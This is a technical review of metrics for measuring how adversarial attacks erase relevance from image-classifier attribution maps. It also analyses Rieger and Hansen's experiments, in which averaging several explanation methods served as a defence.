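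Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, call the region share the energy ratio. They used it to check whether Grad-CAM highlights an adversarial patch, a small square pasted onto an image to change its label. They also gave a baseline, which is the share the region would have if the map were completely flat:

$$a = \frac{|A|}{d}.$$

Their patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, so its baseline was 8.2 per cent, the fraction of the image it covered. A share of 8 per cent would be close to the baseline for that patch, but only about a third of the baseline for a region covering a quarter of the image.

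In the 4 by 4 example, the baseline is 0.25, the share of relevance the centre would hold in a flat map. The centre held 1.6 times that share before the attack and 0.16 times afterwards. An attack that only blurred the map into uniform grey would leave a retained relevance of $0.25/0.40$, or 62.5 per cent, so it would appear to have removed more than a third of the region's relevance.

Some studies turn such a measurement into a success rate. For $N$ images and a threshold $\tau$, this is

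$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_n \le \tau],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if image $n$ meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The Fooling Success Rate, which appears in work on model manipulation, is a rate of this kind, though it applies its threshold to a different quantity. A success rate is easy to read but hides how close the cases were. If every image retained 11 per cent of its relevance, a threshold of 10 per cent would give a success rate of zero. If every image retained 9 per cent, the rate would be 100 per cent.

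A threshold can also apply to the pixels of one map. Subramanya and colleagues drew a box around all pixels with values above 0.15 and compared it with a box around the labelled object. If 0.15 means 15 per cent of the map's highest value, the first box covers the entire 4 by 4 map before the attack. The even attack pushes the centre pixels below the threshold, but the box still covers the entire map because the outer ring stays above it. After the corner attack, the box shrinks to a single pixel.

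### Similarity of the whole maps

Retained relevance doesn't describe the rest of the map, so most studies also report a measure of similarity or distance between the two complete maps. In the example, these measures give very different results:

| Measure | Unchanged map | Even attack | Corner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained relevance | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Top-4 intersection | 100% | 0% | 0% |
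| Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 | −0.92 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −1 | −0.21 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| SSIM (one window, no constants) | 1 | −0.95 | −0.06 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0233 |
| Histogram intersection | 100% | 64% | 42% |
| Centre-of-mass shift | 0 | 0 | 1.27 pixels |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 0.41 pixels | 1.38 pixels |

**Top-k intersection** is the fraction of the $k$ pixels with the highest relevance before the attack that are still in the top $k$ afterwards. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of top pixels before and after, it equals $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$. It ignores how much relevance each pixel holds, so a pixel that drops just below the cut-off counts as fully lost. Ghorbani and colleagues used the top 1,000 pixels, about 2 per cent of an ImageNet image. Random noise alone, at their largest setting, reduced the overlap to less than 30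 per cent on average.

The result also depends on $k$. Two random maps would share a fraction $k/d$ of their top pixels on average, so the overlap expected by chance grows with $k$. Rieger and Hansen chose the top 10 per cent ad hoc. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares the maps of separately trained networks, gives results for 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent to avoid relying on one cut-off.

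**Pearson and Spearman correlation.** The Pearson correlation measures whether pixels above the average in one map are also above the average in the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(m'_i - \bar m')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m'_i - \bar m')^2}}.$$

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks instead of their values. Neither correlation shows how much relevance a region has lost. Suppose a mild attack leaves the centre pixels at 0.07 and the outer pixels at 0.06. The centre has lost 30 per cent of its relevance, but both correlations are still 1 and the top-4 intersection is still 100 per cent. If the attack goes slightly further and leaves the centre pixels at 0.06 and the outer ones at about 0.063, both correlations drop to −1, the same value they would have if the centre were nearly empty.

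The corner attack changes the map more than the even attack does, but its Pearson correlation is higher, at −0.21 instead of −1. This is because the single bright pixel accounts for most of the variation in the new map, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Spearman correlation is less sensitive to that pixel because the pixel gets the highest of 16 ranks whether it holds 4 or 63 per cent of the relevance. But Spearman gives every rank the same weight, so on a real map the order of tens of thousands of faint pixels can outweigh the order of the bright ones.

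**Cosine similarity.** *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports this measure alongside top-k intersection and Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of pixels keep their order. The formula is

$$\cos(m, m') = \frac{\sum_i m_i m'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i'^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity differs from Pearson correlation only in that it doesn't subtract the average from each map. For the even attack, this changes the result from −1 to 0.71. When no score is negative, the cosine can't fall below zero, so even a fairly high value may be weak evidence that the explanation survived.

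**SSIM.** The structural similarity index compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For one window, with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{mm'}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{mm'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}.$$

The small constants prevent division by zero. They are usually $c_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $c_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. They can distort SSIM scores for maps that sum to one. In the 4 by 4 example, setting $L = 1$ changes the score for the even attack from −0.95 to about −0.2. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the entries are so small that with $L = 1$ the constants are much larger than the other terms, and almost any two maps score close to 1. Researchers can avoid this by setting $L$ to the actual range of the maps.

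**Mean squared error** is the average squared change per pixel, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (m'_i - m_i)^2$. Because of the squaring, a few large changes dominate. The corner attack has more than eight times the error of the even attack, and one pixel contributes 90 per cent of the corner attack's error. The same effect may explain why correlation and error gave different results in Rieger and Hansen's target-map experiments. The attack raised the Pearson correlation with the target by similar amounts for two methods, 0.74 for gradient saliency and 0.77 for guided backpropagation, but the error fell three and a half times as much for guided backpropagation.

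**Histogram intersection.** Despite its name, this measure compares the maps pixel by pixel. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, list it among the standard measures for maps that predict where people look. It adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

$$\text{HI} = \sum_i \min(m_i, m'_i).$$

The result is the fraction of the relevance that has stayed where it was, so $1 - \text{HI}$ is the fraction that has moved. It is closely related to the region share. If the region's share falls from $s$ to $s'$, at least $s - s'$ of the relevance must have moved, and therefore

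$$\text{HI} \le 1 - (s - s').$$

In the example, the limit is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. The even attack reaches it because all the relevance that moved came out of the centre. The corner attack has an intersection of 0.42, so a further 0.22 moved from one outer pixel to another. Together, retained relevance and histogram intersection separate damage to the region from movement elsewhere. The intersection alone would not be enough, because an attack can empty a region that holds only 5 per cent of the relevance and leave the intersection at 95 per cent.

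The map's centre of mass is $\sum_i m_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. The **centre-of-mass shift** is the distance the attack moves it, $\big\|\sum_i m'_i p_i - \sum_i m_i p_i\big\|$. The corner attack moves the centre by 1.27 pixels. The even attack doesn't move it at all, because it pushes relevance outwards equally in every direction. Missing the even attack is a serious weakness for a measure used in an experiment that blanks the middle of the map.

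The earth mover's distance solves this problem. It is the smallest total of relevance moved times distance needed to turn one map into the other, and it is 0.41 pixels for the even attack. But Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* that it is often very slow to compute.

### Choices that change the answer

Even with a precise formula, researchers still have to choose how to handle scaling, signs and averaging. Two studies of the same attack can differ on each of these choices and report very different values for retained relevance.

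**Scaled or raw relevance.** The region share doesn't show whether an attack lowered the scores inside the region or raised those outside it. Suppose that the centre pixels have raw scores of 10 and the outer pixels have 5. An attack that changes these to 1 and 8 produces the even attack's map. So does an attack that leaves the centre at 10 and raises the outer pixels to 80. In the first case the network's measured sensitivity to the centre has dropped by 90 per cent, while in the second it is the same as before. The raw ratio tells them apart:

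$$R_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |r'_i|}{\sum_{i \in A} |r_i|},$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the raw scores before and after the attack. It is 10 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

The explanation method affects which of these can happen. Gradients can grow without limit while the class score stays the same. Integrated gradients leaves an attack less freedom because completeness fixes the sum of the signed scores. If the attack preserves the class score, the positive scores outside the region can grow only if other scores fall.

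The scaled map uses absolute values, so it can't show when relevance changes sign. Suppose an attack turns four centre pixels from +10 to −10. The region retains all of its relevance if researchers measure by absolute value, and none if they keep only positive scores. Neither result shows that the pixels now count against the class.

Studies treat negative scores differently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested whether maps change when the network's weights are randomised, reports Spearman correlations both with and without absolute values. In their first preprint, Rieger and Hansen kept only positive evidence for ImageNet when testing how accurate the methods were. They found that this made a negligible difference in those tests, but it might still matter under attack. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also removes negative scores, because it compares maps with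 records of where people looked, which have no negative values. It warns that the method of converting raw scores into a distribution determines which properties of the explanation survive the comparison.

Retained relevance does not account for the size of the region. Dividing both shares by the same baseline area $a$ leaves their ratio unchanged, so a result of 10 per cent could describe a small patch or half the image. To empty a small region, an attacker may only need to move relevance a few pixels across its border, where it still falls on the same object. Emptying a large region requires moving relevance further. Recomputing the share with a slightly wider region would show whether the relevance has only moved just outside the original border.

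With many images, researchers can average the images' retained relevance, or divide the average share after the attack by the average share before it. Suppose one image's share falls from 0.60 to 0.03 and another's from 0.05 to 0.04. The first image retains 5 per cent and the second 80 per cent, so the average is 42.5 per cent. The ratio of the averages is $0.035/0.325$, or about 11 per cent.

The mean of the individual ratios gives every image the same weight, including images whose region never held much of the explanation. The ratio of the averages gives more weight to images where there was more to erase. The percentages in Rieger and Hansen's blank-square table match the ratio of the averages to two decimal places. If the region holds a substantial share of the explanation in most images before the attack, the two methods will probably agree fairly well, but the median of the individual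 ratios is safer to report alongside the ratio of the averages than their mean is.

**The similarity of unrelated maps.** A flat map, which contains no information about the image, has a histogram intersection of 85 per cent with the original map. The 64 per cent measured after the even attack therefore doesn't show that nearly two thirds of the explanation survived. To interpret a similarity score, readers need to know the score an unrelated map would get, as well as the score for a perfect match.

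Rieger and Hansen pointed out that this floor differs between explanation methods, because each method's maps have a structure of their own. For a target-map attack with target $h^t$ and similarity measure $q$, they reported the difference

$$q\big(h^t, h(x')\big) - q\big(h^t, h(x)\big),$$

which is how much more the map resembles the target after the attack than before it. In region erasure there may be no complete target map. The corresponding check is to compare the original map with maps of other images, made by the same method, and see whether the attacked map resembles the original any more than they do.

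*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows how much an explanation method can raise the baseline similarity between maps. The paper compares two versions of ResNet-50, an ordinary one and one trained to resist adversarial noise, on 1,735 images that both classified correctly. The SSIM between the two networks' gradient maps averaged 0.239, but rose to 0.377 when a guided backpropagation map replaced the ordinary network's gradient map. SmoothGrad also increased the similarity, by a factor of up to about 1.4. The networks had not changed, so the extra similarity came from the smoother appearance of the maps. A method that makes all maps look alike may therefore seem to survive an attack well.

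### What do people notice?

An attack on an explanation works by misleading the person who looks at the map, so a good measure should agree with what people see. There is little evidence about which measures do. Ghorbani and colleagues compared rank correlation, top-1,000 intersection and centre-of-mass shift, and found that the shift matched the perceived change best. They judged this by looking at the maps and describe no formal test with viewers. Their mass-centre attack produced both the largest shifts and the most noticeable changes. The finding may not hold when an attack blanks the centre of the map, because the centre of mass can stay in place even when the hole is obvious.

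Rieger and Hansen reported informally that mean squared error doesn't align well with perceived changes, probably because it is sensitive to outliers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses four similarity measures and cautions that researchers are still working out how to quantify human visual perception.

The largest test with people comes from a neighbouring field, eye-movement prediction. Xia and colleagues showed 16 people a map of where viewers had looked at a photograph, together with two computer predictions, and asked which prediction was more similar to the map. They collected 134,400 answers to 8,400 questions, then checked how often each of ten standard measures ranked the same prediction higher as the participants did. The best measure matched their choice 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a set of 50 images, Pearson correlation reached 55.9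 per cent, histogram intersection 50.9 per cent and the earth mover's distance 47.9 per cent. A neural network they trained on the answers for other images reached 88.8 per cent.

This is a reason not to treat histogram intersection as a measure of what a viewer perceives. But fixation maps are smoother than most attribution maps, and many of the questions offered a choice between two poor predictions. Participants said the most important factor was whether the brightest and darkest areas overlapped. This gives some support to region share, which measures whether a previously bright area has gone dark.

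The display also matters. Bylinskii and colleagues note that the brightest locations drive visual comparisons and that people hardly perceive small values. If the brightest pixel is shown as white, the centre pixels after the even attack have an eighth of its brightness and are surrounded by a bright ring, so the hole is easy to see. After the corner attack, the centre pixels have less than 2 per cent of the peak brightness and the other outer pixels about 5 per cent, so a viewer would see one bright spot on an almost black map. The hole would be hard to see, although the retained relevance is the same as after the even attack.

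Researchers often adjust how their maps are displayed to bring out faint details. Xia and colleagues stretched the contrast to make small values visible, and Rieger and Hansen cut off the brightest 1 per cent of values. Either step could change what a viewer concludes about the same map.

### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual measures make explanations look more fragile than they are. If every bright pixel moves by one position, the top-k intersection can fall to zero, but a person would see the same map. They propose counting a top pixel as preserved if there is a match nearby. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Their two measures are

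$$\text{LENS-prec} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}.$$

One measure is the fraction of old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and another is the fraction of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary top-k intersection. Rank correlations are computed as usual after replacing each score with the average over its window.

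Counting small shifts as matches makes a large difference. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small grey images, the top-k attack reduced the ordinary intersection for integrated gradients to around 40 per cent. LENS-prec with $w = 1$ stayed above 90 per cent, so most of the top pixels had moved by at most one position. For a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, random noise reduced the ordinary intersection for integrated gradients to 26 per cent, but LENS-recall with $w = 3$ was 71 per cent. For LRP, the figures were 10 and 25 per cent, so not all of the apparent damage came from small shifts.

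Kamath and colleagues also changed how the top pixels are selected, excluding the neighbours of each chosen pixel before choosing the next brightest, so that the selection covers several parts of an object. For one photograph of a flower, the ordinary intersection was 0.14, and combining this selection with a tolerance of two pixels raised the score to 0.95. Some of this increase may come from the wider coverage alone. A thousand windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the size for $w = 3$, can cover 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a typical image. If the selected pixels are well spread out, two unrelated maps could also score highly, so it is particularly important to compare scores on this measure with those for unrelated maps.

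They supported their measures with a survey in which participants saw a flower image with its original map and the map after noise or an attack. About 70 per cent of the answers agreed with LENS-prec and 30 per cent with top-k intersection. An answer counted as agreeing with LENS-prec if it said that the maps were the same, that they differed but both related to the image, or that the altered map was better. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k. The survey suggests that people often tolerate the changes, but it is weaker evidence that LENS-prec tracks how much change they see.

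For region erasure, the tolerance must be small compared with the region. In the 4 by 4 example, every outer pixel touches a centre pixel, so LENS-recall with $w = 1$ is 100 per cent after either attack, even though the top-4 intersection is zero. A region share already ignores movement inside the region, so the criticism applies to it only at the border.

A high LENS score may also reflect the attacker's goal, since the top-k attack can succeed by moving relevance to neighbouring pixels. Kamath and colleagues tried an attack aimed directly at LENS-prec, but it did worse by both measures. They concluded that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. Region erasure has a different goal from the top-k attack, so LENS results for the top-k attack don't show how well a region would survive erasure.

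### Comparing images with similar class scores

A more recent proposal changes which images researchers compare, rather than how they compare the maps. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that most tests call two images similar because their pixels are close. The network may nevertheless give them different class scores, and then a faithful explanation should change too. In their definition, an image $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ only if

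$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps of $x$ and its similar images:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

Here $g$ is the explanation method, and lower values mean greater robustness. The similar images came from generative networks, one trained for each original image with a penalty for differences in the class score.

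Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one accurate network and one poor one; on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. The order changed under an older measure, which compares an image with nearby training images. On CIFAR-10, that measure ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network but fourth for the poor one. Kiourti and colleagues take OSR's stable order as a sign that it measures the explanation method rather than the network.

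The order may also be stable because the formula, as written, compares the maps without scaling them to a common total, so a method with small raw scores would get a low OSR on any network. The limit on the class score is also loose in practice, since $\delta$ was deliberately set high, and the example images used 5 points of raw score.

OSR can't replace retained relevance, because it is an average over generated images and an attacker needs only one. An image that empties the region of relevance with almost no change in class score could meet the definition of similarity and still have very little effect on the average. A steady map can also be inaccurate. SmoothGrad came second in robustness in these experiments but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well the scores predict the drop in output when pixels are removed. The objection is still a reason for erasure studies to report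 the change in class score. If an attack lowers that score considerably, some of the change in the map may be a correct response to weaker evidence.

### What should an erasure study report?

No single measure covers the damage to the region, the changes elsewhere and the side effects of the attack. A minimal set of numbers would be:

1. The region's area as a fraction of the map, which is also its share in a flat map.
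2. The average region share before and after the attack, with the treatment of negative scores.
3. The median retained relevance across images and the range of the middle half, so that a few extreme cases can't hide the usual result.
4. The raw relevance after the attack divided by the raw relevance before it, separately for the inside and the outside of the region.
5. The histogram intersection of the whole maps, next to the same figure for maps of unrelated images.
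6. The retained relevance after random noise of the same strength, if the attack changes the image.
7. The fraction of images that keep their class, the typical change in class score, and the size of the change to the image. For a model manipulation, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images takes the place of the last figure.

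## What happened when researchers blanked the centre of the map?

In 2020, Rieger and Hansen tried to erase the centre of attribution maps from four explanation methods and from an average of three methods. Every map lost most of the relevance in that region, although the attacker changed only the image. The average kept more than any single method, so they proposed averaging as a defence. They published the experiment twice, in a preprint revised in March 2020 and a workshop paper of July 2020, and the numbers in the two versions differ greatly.

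### The attack

Rieger and Hansen used VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, which is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used images from its validation set and averaged their results over 100 images unless they noted otherwise. The attacker had full access to the network but could change only the image, and aimed for a map with no relevance in a square at the centre.

The four single methods were gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP. The attacker ran a separate attack on each, producing a different set of altered images. The fifth target was an aggregate explanation, the average of the LRP, guided backpropagation and saliency maps. For this attack, the attacker knew which methods went into the average and in what proportions, and ran the search against the average. The search took 1,500 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, which sets the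 size of each step.

Rieger and Hansen left integrated gradients out of the average because it takes about thirty times as much computation as the other methods. They left Grad-CAM out of the experiments entirely because they concentrated on methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. They name SmoothGrad as a comparison, but neither version of the paper reports a result for an attack on it.

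### Two versions of the result

The table gives the average region share of the square before and after the attack, and the retained relevance.

| Attacked map | March: before | March: after | March: retained | July: before | July: after | July: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.09 | 0.0184 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.0205 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.11 | 0.0026 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.0076 | 2% |
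| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.0231 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.0148 | 4% |
| LRP | 0.11 | 0.0017 | 2% | 0.37 | 0.0041 | 1% |
| Aggregate | 0.10 | 0.0309 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.0510 | 14% |

Both versions describe the square as a quarter of the image's size, yet the starting shares in July are nearly four times those in March. Neither version explains the difference, which probably arises because the March square was a quarter of the image's width and height, while the July square was a quarter of its area. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the square would be 56 by 56 pixels in March and 112 by 112 in July.

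This is an inference, but the shares fit it well. In a flat map, the smaller square would have a share of 0.0625 and the larger one 0.25. The centre held 1.4 to 1.8 times its flat share in March and 1.4 to 1.6 times in July. If the March square had covered a quarter of the area, the centre would have held less than half its flat share in March but more than its flat share in July, even though the network was the same. The figures for Rieger and Hansen's other attack, which imposed a complete target map, are identical in the two versions, so only the square seems to have changed.

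The change has a large effect on the main result. The aggregate retained 31 per cent of the relevance in the small square but only 14 per cent in the large one. Its lead over the best single method grew, from about 1.5 times the figure for integrated gradients to 2.3 times the figure for saliency. Each of those two methods fell from about a fifth to about a twentieth. Both versions support the aggregate's first place and the near-total loss of relevance for guided backpropagation and LRP, but not the order of saliency and integrated gradients, which changed places.

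It's surprising that the small square kept more. Relevance has a shorter distance to travel out of a small region, so an attacker might expect to empty it more easily. Rieger and Hansen don't discuss why, but one possible reason is that the search stops after a fixed number of steps, and a region with fewer pixels may give it a weaker signal relative to the penalty for changing the network's outputs.

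The figures for integrated gradients suggest that the March attack was weaker than it could have been. It targeted the small square and left a share of 0.0231 there. The July attack targeted the large square, which contains the small one, and left 0.0148 in the whole of it, so the small square held at most that much. If the two versions used the same images, aiming at the large square would have erased more from the small one, and retained relevance would have been at most 13 per cent instead of 21. This comparison ignores the size of the change to the image, which neither version gives for the erasure attack.

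### What does averaging guarantee?

To build the aggregate, Rieger and Hansen scale each method's map to sum to one and take the plain average. With $J$ methods and maps $m_1, \dots, m_J$, it is

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} m_j.$$

The scaling stops a method with large raw scores from dominating. The equal weights reflect an assumption that all the methods are equally good.

The mathematical argument for averaging starts from a hypothetical true explanation $t$. The error of a map is its squared distance from $t$. To compare the average map with its members, split each member's deviation from the truth into two parts, $m_j - t = (m_j - \bar m) + (\bar m - t)$, then square and average over the methods. The cross term contains the sum of all the $m_j - \bar m$, which is zero by the definition of an average. What remains is

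$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|m_j - t\|^2}_{\text{average error of the members}} \;=\; \underbrace{\|\bar m - t\|^2}_{\text{error of the aggregate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|m_j - \bar m\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Disagreement can't be negative, so the aggregate's error is never larger than the average error of the individual methods. The two are equal only if all the methods produce the same map. Statisticians use the same identity, a form of the bias-variance decomposition, to explain why averaging several models' predictions often helps.

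A two-pixel example shows how limited the guarantee is. Suppose the true map is (0.4, 0.6), and three methods give (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Their errors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0, or 0.133 on average. The aggregate is (0.6, 0.4), with an error of 0.08, and the remaining 0.053 of the average error is disagreement between the methods. The aggregate beats the average member, but the third method matches the true map exactly, so averaging it with the others makes the explanation worse.

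The identity also holds for an image that an attacker has altered, but it doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose the attacker finds an image for which all three methods give (0, 1). The disagreement is then zero, so the aggregate has the same error as each method, 0.32. An attacker who targets the average is searching for an image on which the methods are all wrong in the same way.

The same algebra applies to the changes in the maps. If $d_j$ is the change that an attack causes in method $j$'s map, and $\bar d$ is the change in the aggregate, then

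$$\|\bar d\|^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|d_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|d_j - \bar d\|^2.$$

The aggregate moves less than its members to the extent that they move in different directions. Random noise doesn't systematically push them all the same way, but an attacker has a reason to.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, extended the identity to weighted averages and to a class of quality measures. They link it to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby on ensembles of neural networks. They also measured how much maps change when small random noise is added to the image, using 500 ImageNet photographs and seven explanation methods. On VGG16, the plain average of the seven maps had a sensitivity score of 0.596, where lower is steadier. The individual methods' scores averaged about 0.81, which is consistent with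 the identity, but guided backpropagation alone scored 0.515. On four of the five networks they tested, the plain average was less steady than the best single method.

Guided backpropagation was the steadiest single method on VGG16 under random noise, but it retained only 2 per cent of the centre in both versions of the blank-square test. Stability under noise is evidently a poor guide to how well a method withstands a directed attack.

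Decker and colleagues got better results by choosing the weights separately for each prediction. Weights chosen for stability lowered the score on VGG16 to 0.424, below that of any individual method. But they tested these weights against random changes, not against an attacker who knows how the user computes the weights. They also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods could carry over to the aggregate, and recommend combining a diverse set of methods.

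Researchers disagree about whether an aggregate can be more robust than all its members. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied tables of data instead of images, with changes that no attacker had designed. One property they set out for a measure of robustness is that an aggregate should score no higher than its most robust member. Rieger and Hansen's aggregate exceeded that limit in both versions. So did the plain average on one of Decker and colleagues' networks, MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.586 and the most robust member 0.747 (lower is more robust). These studies measure robustness in different ways, but their results make the limit doubtful as a general rule.

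The March preprint contains a second aggregate, which divides the average at each pixel by the methods' disagreement there:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{m_{j,i}}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores at pixel $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a constant. Rieger and Hansen did not attack this version, because a variable in both the numerator and the denominator makes the search awkward. They acknowledge that this is a problem for an attacker but also makes the defence hard to evaluate. The division could even help an attacker. Emptying the region in two of three maps creates disagreement there, and the formula then reduces whatever relevance the third map still holds. With the constant they used, ten times the average standard deviation, this effect would usually be small.

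### One image against three maps

For region erasure, the arithmetic of the aggregate is particularly simple. Its region share is the average of its members' region shares:

$$\bar s(x') = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(s_{\text{LRP}}(x') + s_{\text{GB}}(x') + s_{\text{SM}}(x')\big),$$

where GB stands for guided backpropagation and SM for saliency. The July starting shares of 0.37, 0.41 and 0.34 do average to the aggregate's 0.37.

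When Rieger and Hansen attacked the three methods separately, the shares fell to 0.0041, 0.0076 and 0.0205, an average of about 0.011. The attack on the aggregate left 0.051, nearly five times as much. In March, the corresponding figures were about 0.008 and 0.031. The aggregate's whole advantage comes from restricting the attacker, who can choose the best image for each method when attacking them separately but needs one image that empties all three maps when attacking the aggregate.

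The restriction also gives a guarantee, though a weak one. An image chosen for the average can't empty any member's map more thoroughly than the best image for that member alone, so

$$\min_{x'} \bar s(x') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \min_{x'} s_j(x'),$$

as long as all the attacks may change the image by the same amount. If the separate attacks in July had found the best possible images, the guarantee would be a share of 0.011, or 3 per cent of the original relevance. The other 11 percentage points of the aggregate's 14 depend on the attacker failing to find a better image. The separate searches may not have found the best images either, in which case even the 3 per cent is too high.

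The July figures also show that one small change to an image can damage three explanations at once. After the attack, the three shares averaged 0.051, for a total of 0.153. Since a share can't be negative, no method kept more than 0.153, less than half of what each had at the start. Rieger and Hansen don't give the shares separately, so it isn't clear whether one method kept most of the remaining relevance or all three kept some.

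The researchers conjecture that the aggregate resists attack because averaging several different methods smooths the map, much as SmoothGrad does but with less computation. They did not measure how smooth the aggregate is, so the conflict between the three goals alone may explain the result.

The conflict is probably limited for these three methods, because they all pass a signal backwards through the same network and depend on which ReLUs are on. A change to the image that flips many ReLUs alters all three maps. An aggregate might be harder to attack if it included a different kind of method, such as one that covers parts of the image and records the effect on the class score, but Rieger and Hansen did not test this.

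Both versions state explicitly that the attacker knows about the aggregate and attacks it directly. Baniecki and Biecek instead attribute the aggregate's resistance to the attacker targeting only a single explanation method. The confusion is understandable, because the July paper's conclusion refers to an average "with the originally attacked method included".

If an attacker emptied only one of the three maps, as thoroughly as in the July test, and had no effect on the others, the aggregate would keep between 64 and 72 per cent of its relevance in the square, depending on the method. It kept only 14 per cent against the attacker who targets the average. A user who relies on an aggregate would therefore gain a good deal by keeping its composition secret, provided that an attack on one method leaves the others unchanged.

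### Does an attack on one method carry over to others?

An attack is transferable if an image made to fool one explanation method also fools another. Rieger and Hansen tested this with target-map attacks. They altered 100 images so that the guided backpropagation map would resemble a chosen target, then computed the LRP map of the same altered images. If the attack transferred, both maps should have moved towards their targets by about the same amount. For most images, the LRP map moved much less. Rieger and Hansen took this as support for their hypothesis that an attack exploits gradient irregularities specific to one method. For other pairs of methods, they published scatter plots but no averages.

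*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had earlier reported low transferability for an attack with a different goal. In that attack, the attacker makes the network misclassify the image and tries to keep the map looking normal so that nobody notices. The experiments used ResNet-50 and measured the average distance per pixel between the maps of the original and altered images. The CAM maps differed by only 0.05 when the attack was designed for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, but by 0.24 when it was designed for gradient saliency. An ordinary misclassification attack that ignored the maps gave 0.22, so designing the attack for saliency had not helped to keep the CAM maps looking normal.

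In the same experiments, however, the disguise partly transferred from CAM to RTS, a separate network trained to predict the map directly. Images designed for CAM gave a distance of 0.13 on the RTS maps, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack.

Later experiments found that attacks often do affect other methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on small photographs. Some of the explanation methods in the study are not differentiable, so an attacker can't use their gradients. For these, the attack reused image changes made with saliency or integrated gradients. Most methods could still be manipulated. On CIFAR-10, the exceptions were LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and Anchor, which has a formal guarantee of stability.

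Babadi and Karimipour found the same on CLIP in 2026. They built their attack against the model's own patch-and-text map, then computed maps with three other methods. Two of these, ScoreCAM and RISE, mask parts of the image and record how the output changes, and the third uses gradients. All three maps also shifted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they note that these methods give diffuse, inaccurate maps on CLIP even without an attack.

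The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures of success. Rieger and Hansen measured whether a second map came to resemble a chosen target. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* measured whether a second map stayed the same while the class changed. Both outcomes require the attacker to control the second map precisely. Babadi and Karimipour only looked for displaced relevance, and an attack can displace relevance without controlling where it goes. An attack that fails to produce the desired LRP map may therefore still ruin the original one.

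Region erasure lies between these two cases because the attacker must move relevance out of one particular region but doesn't care where it goes. None of these studies reports how much relevance a region loses in one method's map when the attacker has blanked that region in another method's map. The estimate of 64 to 72 per cent for the less informed attacker therefore rests on an assumption that nobody seems to have checked.

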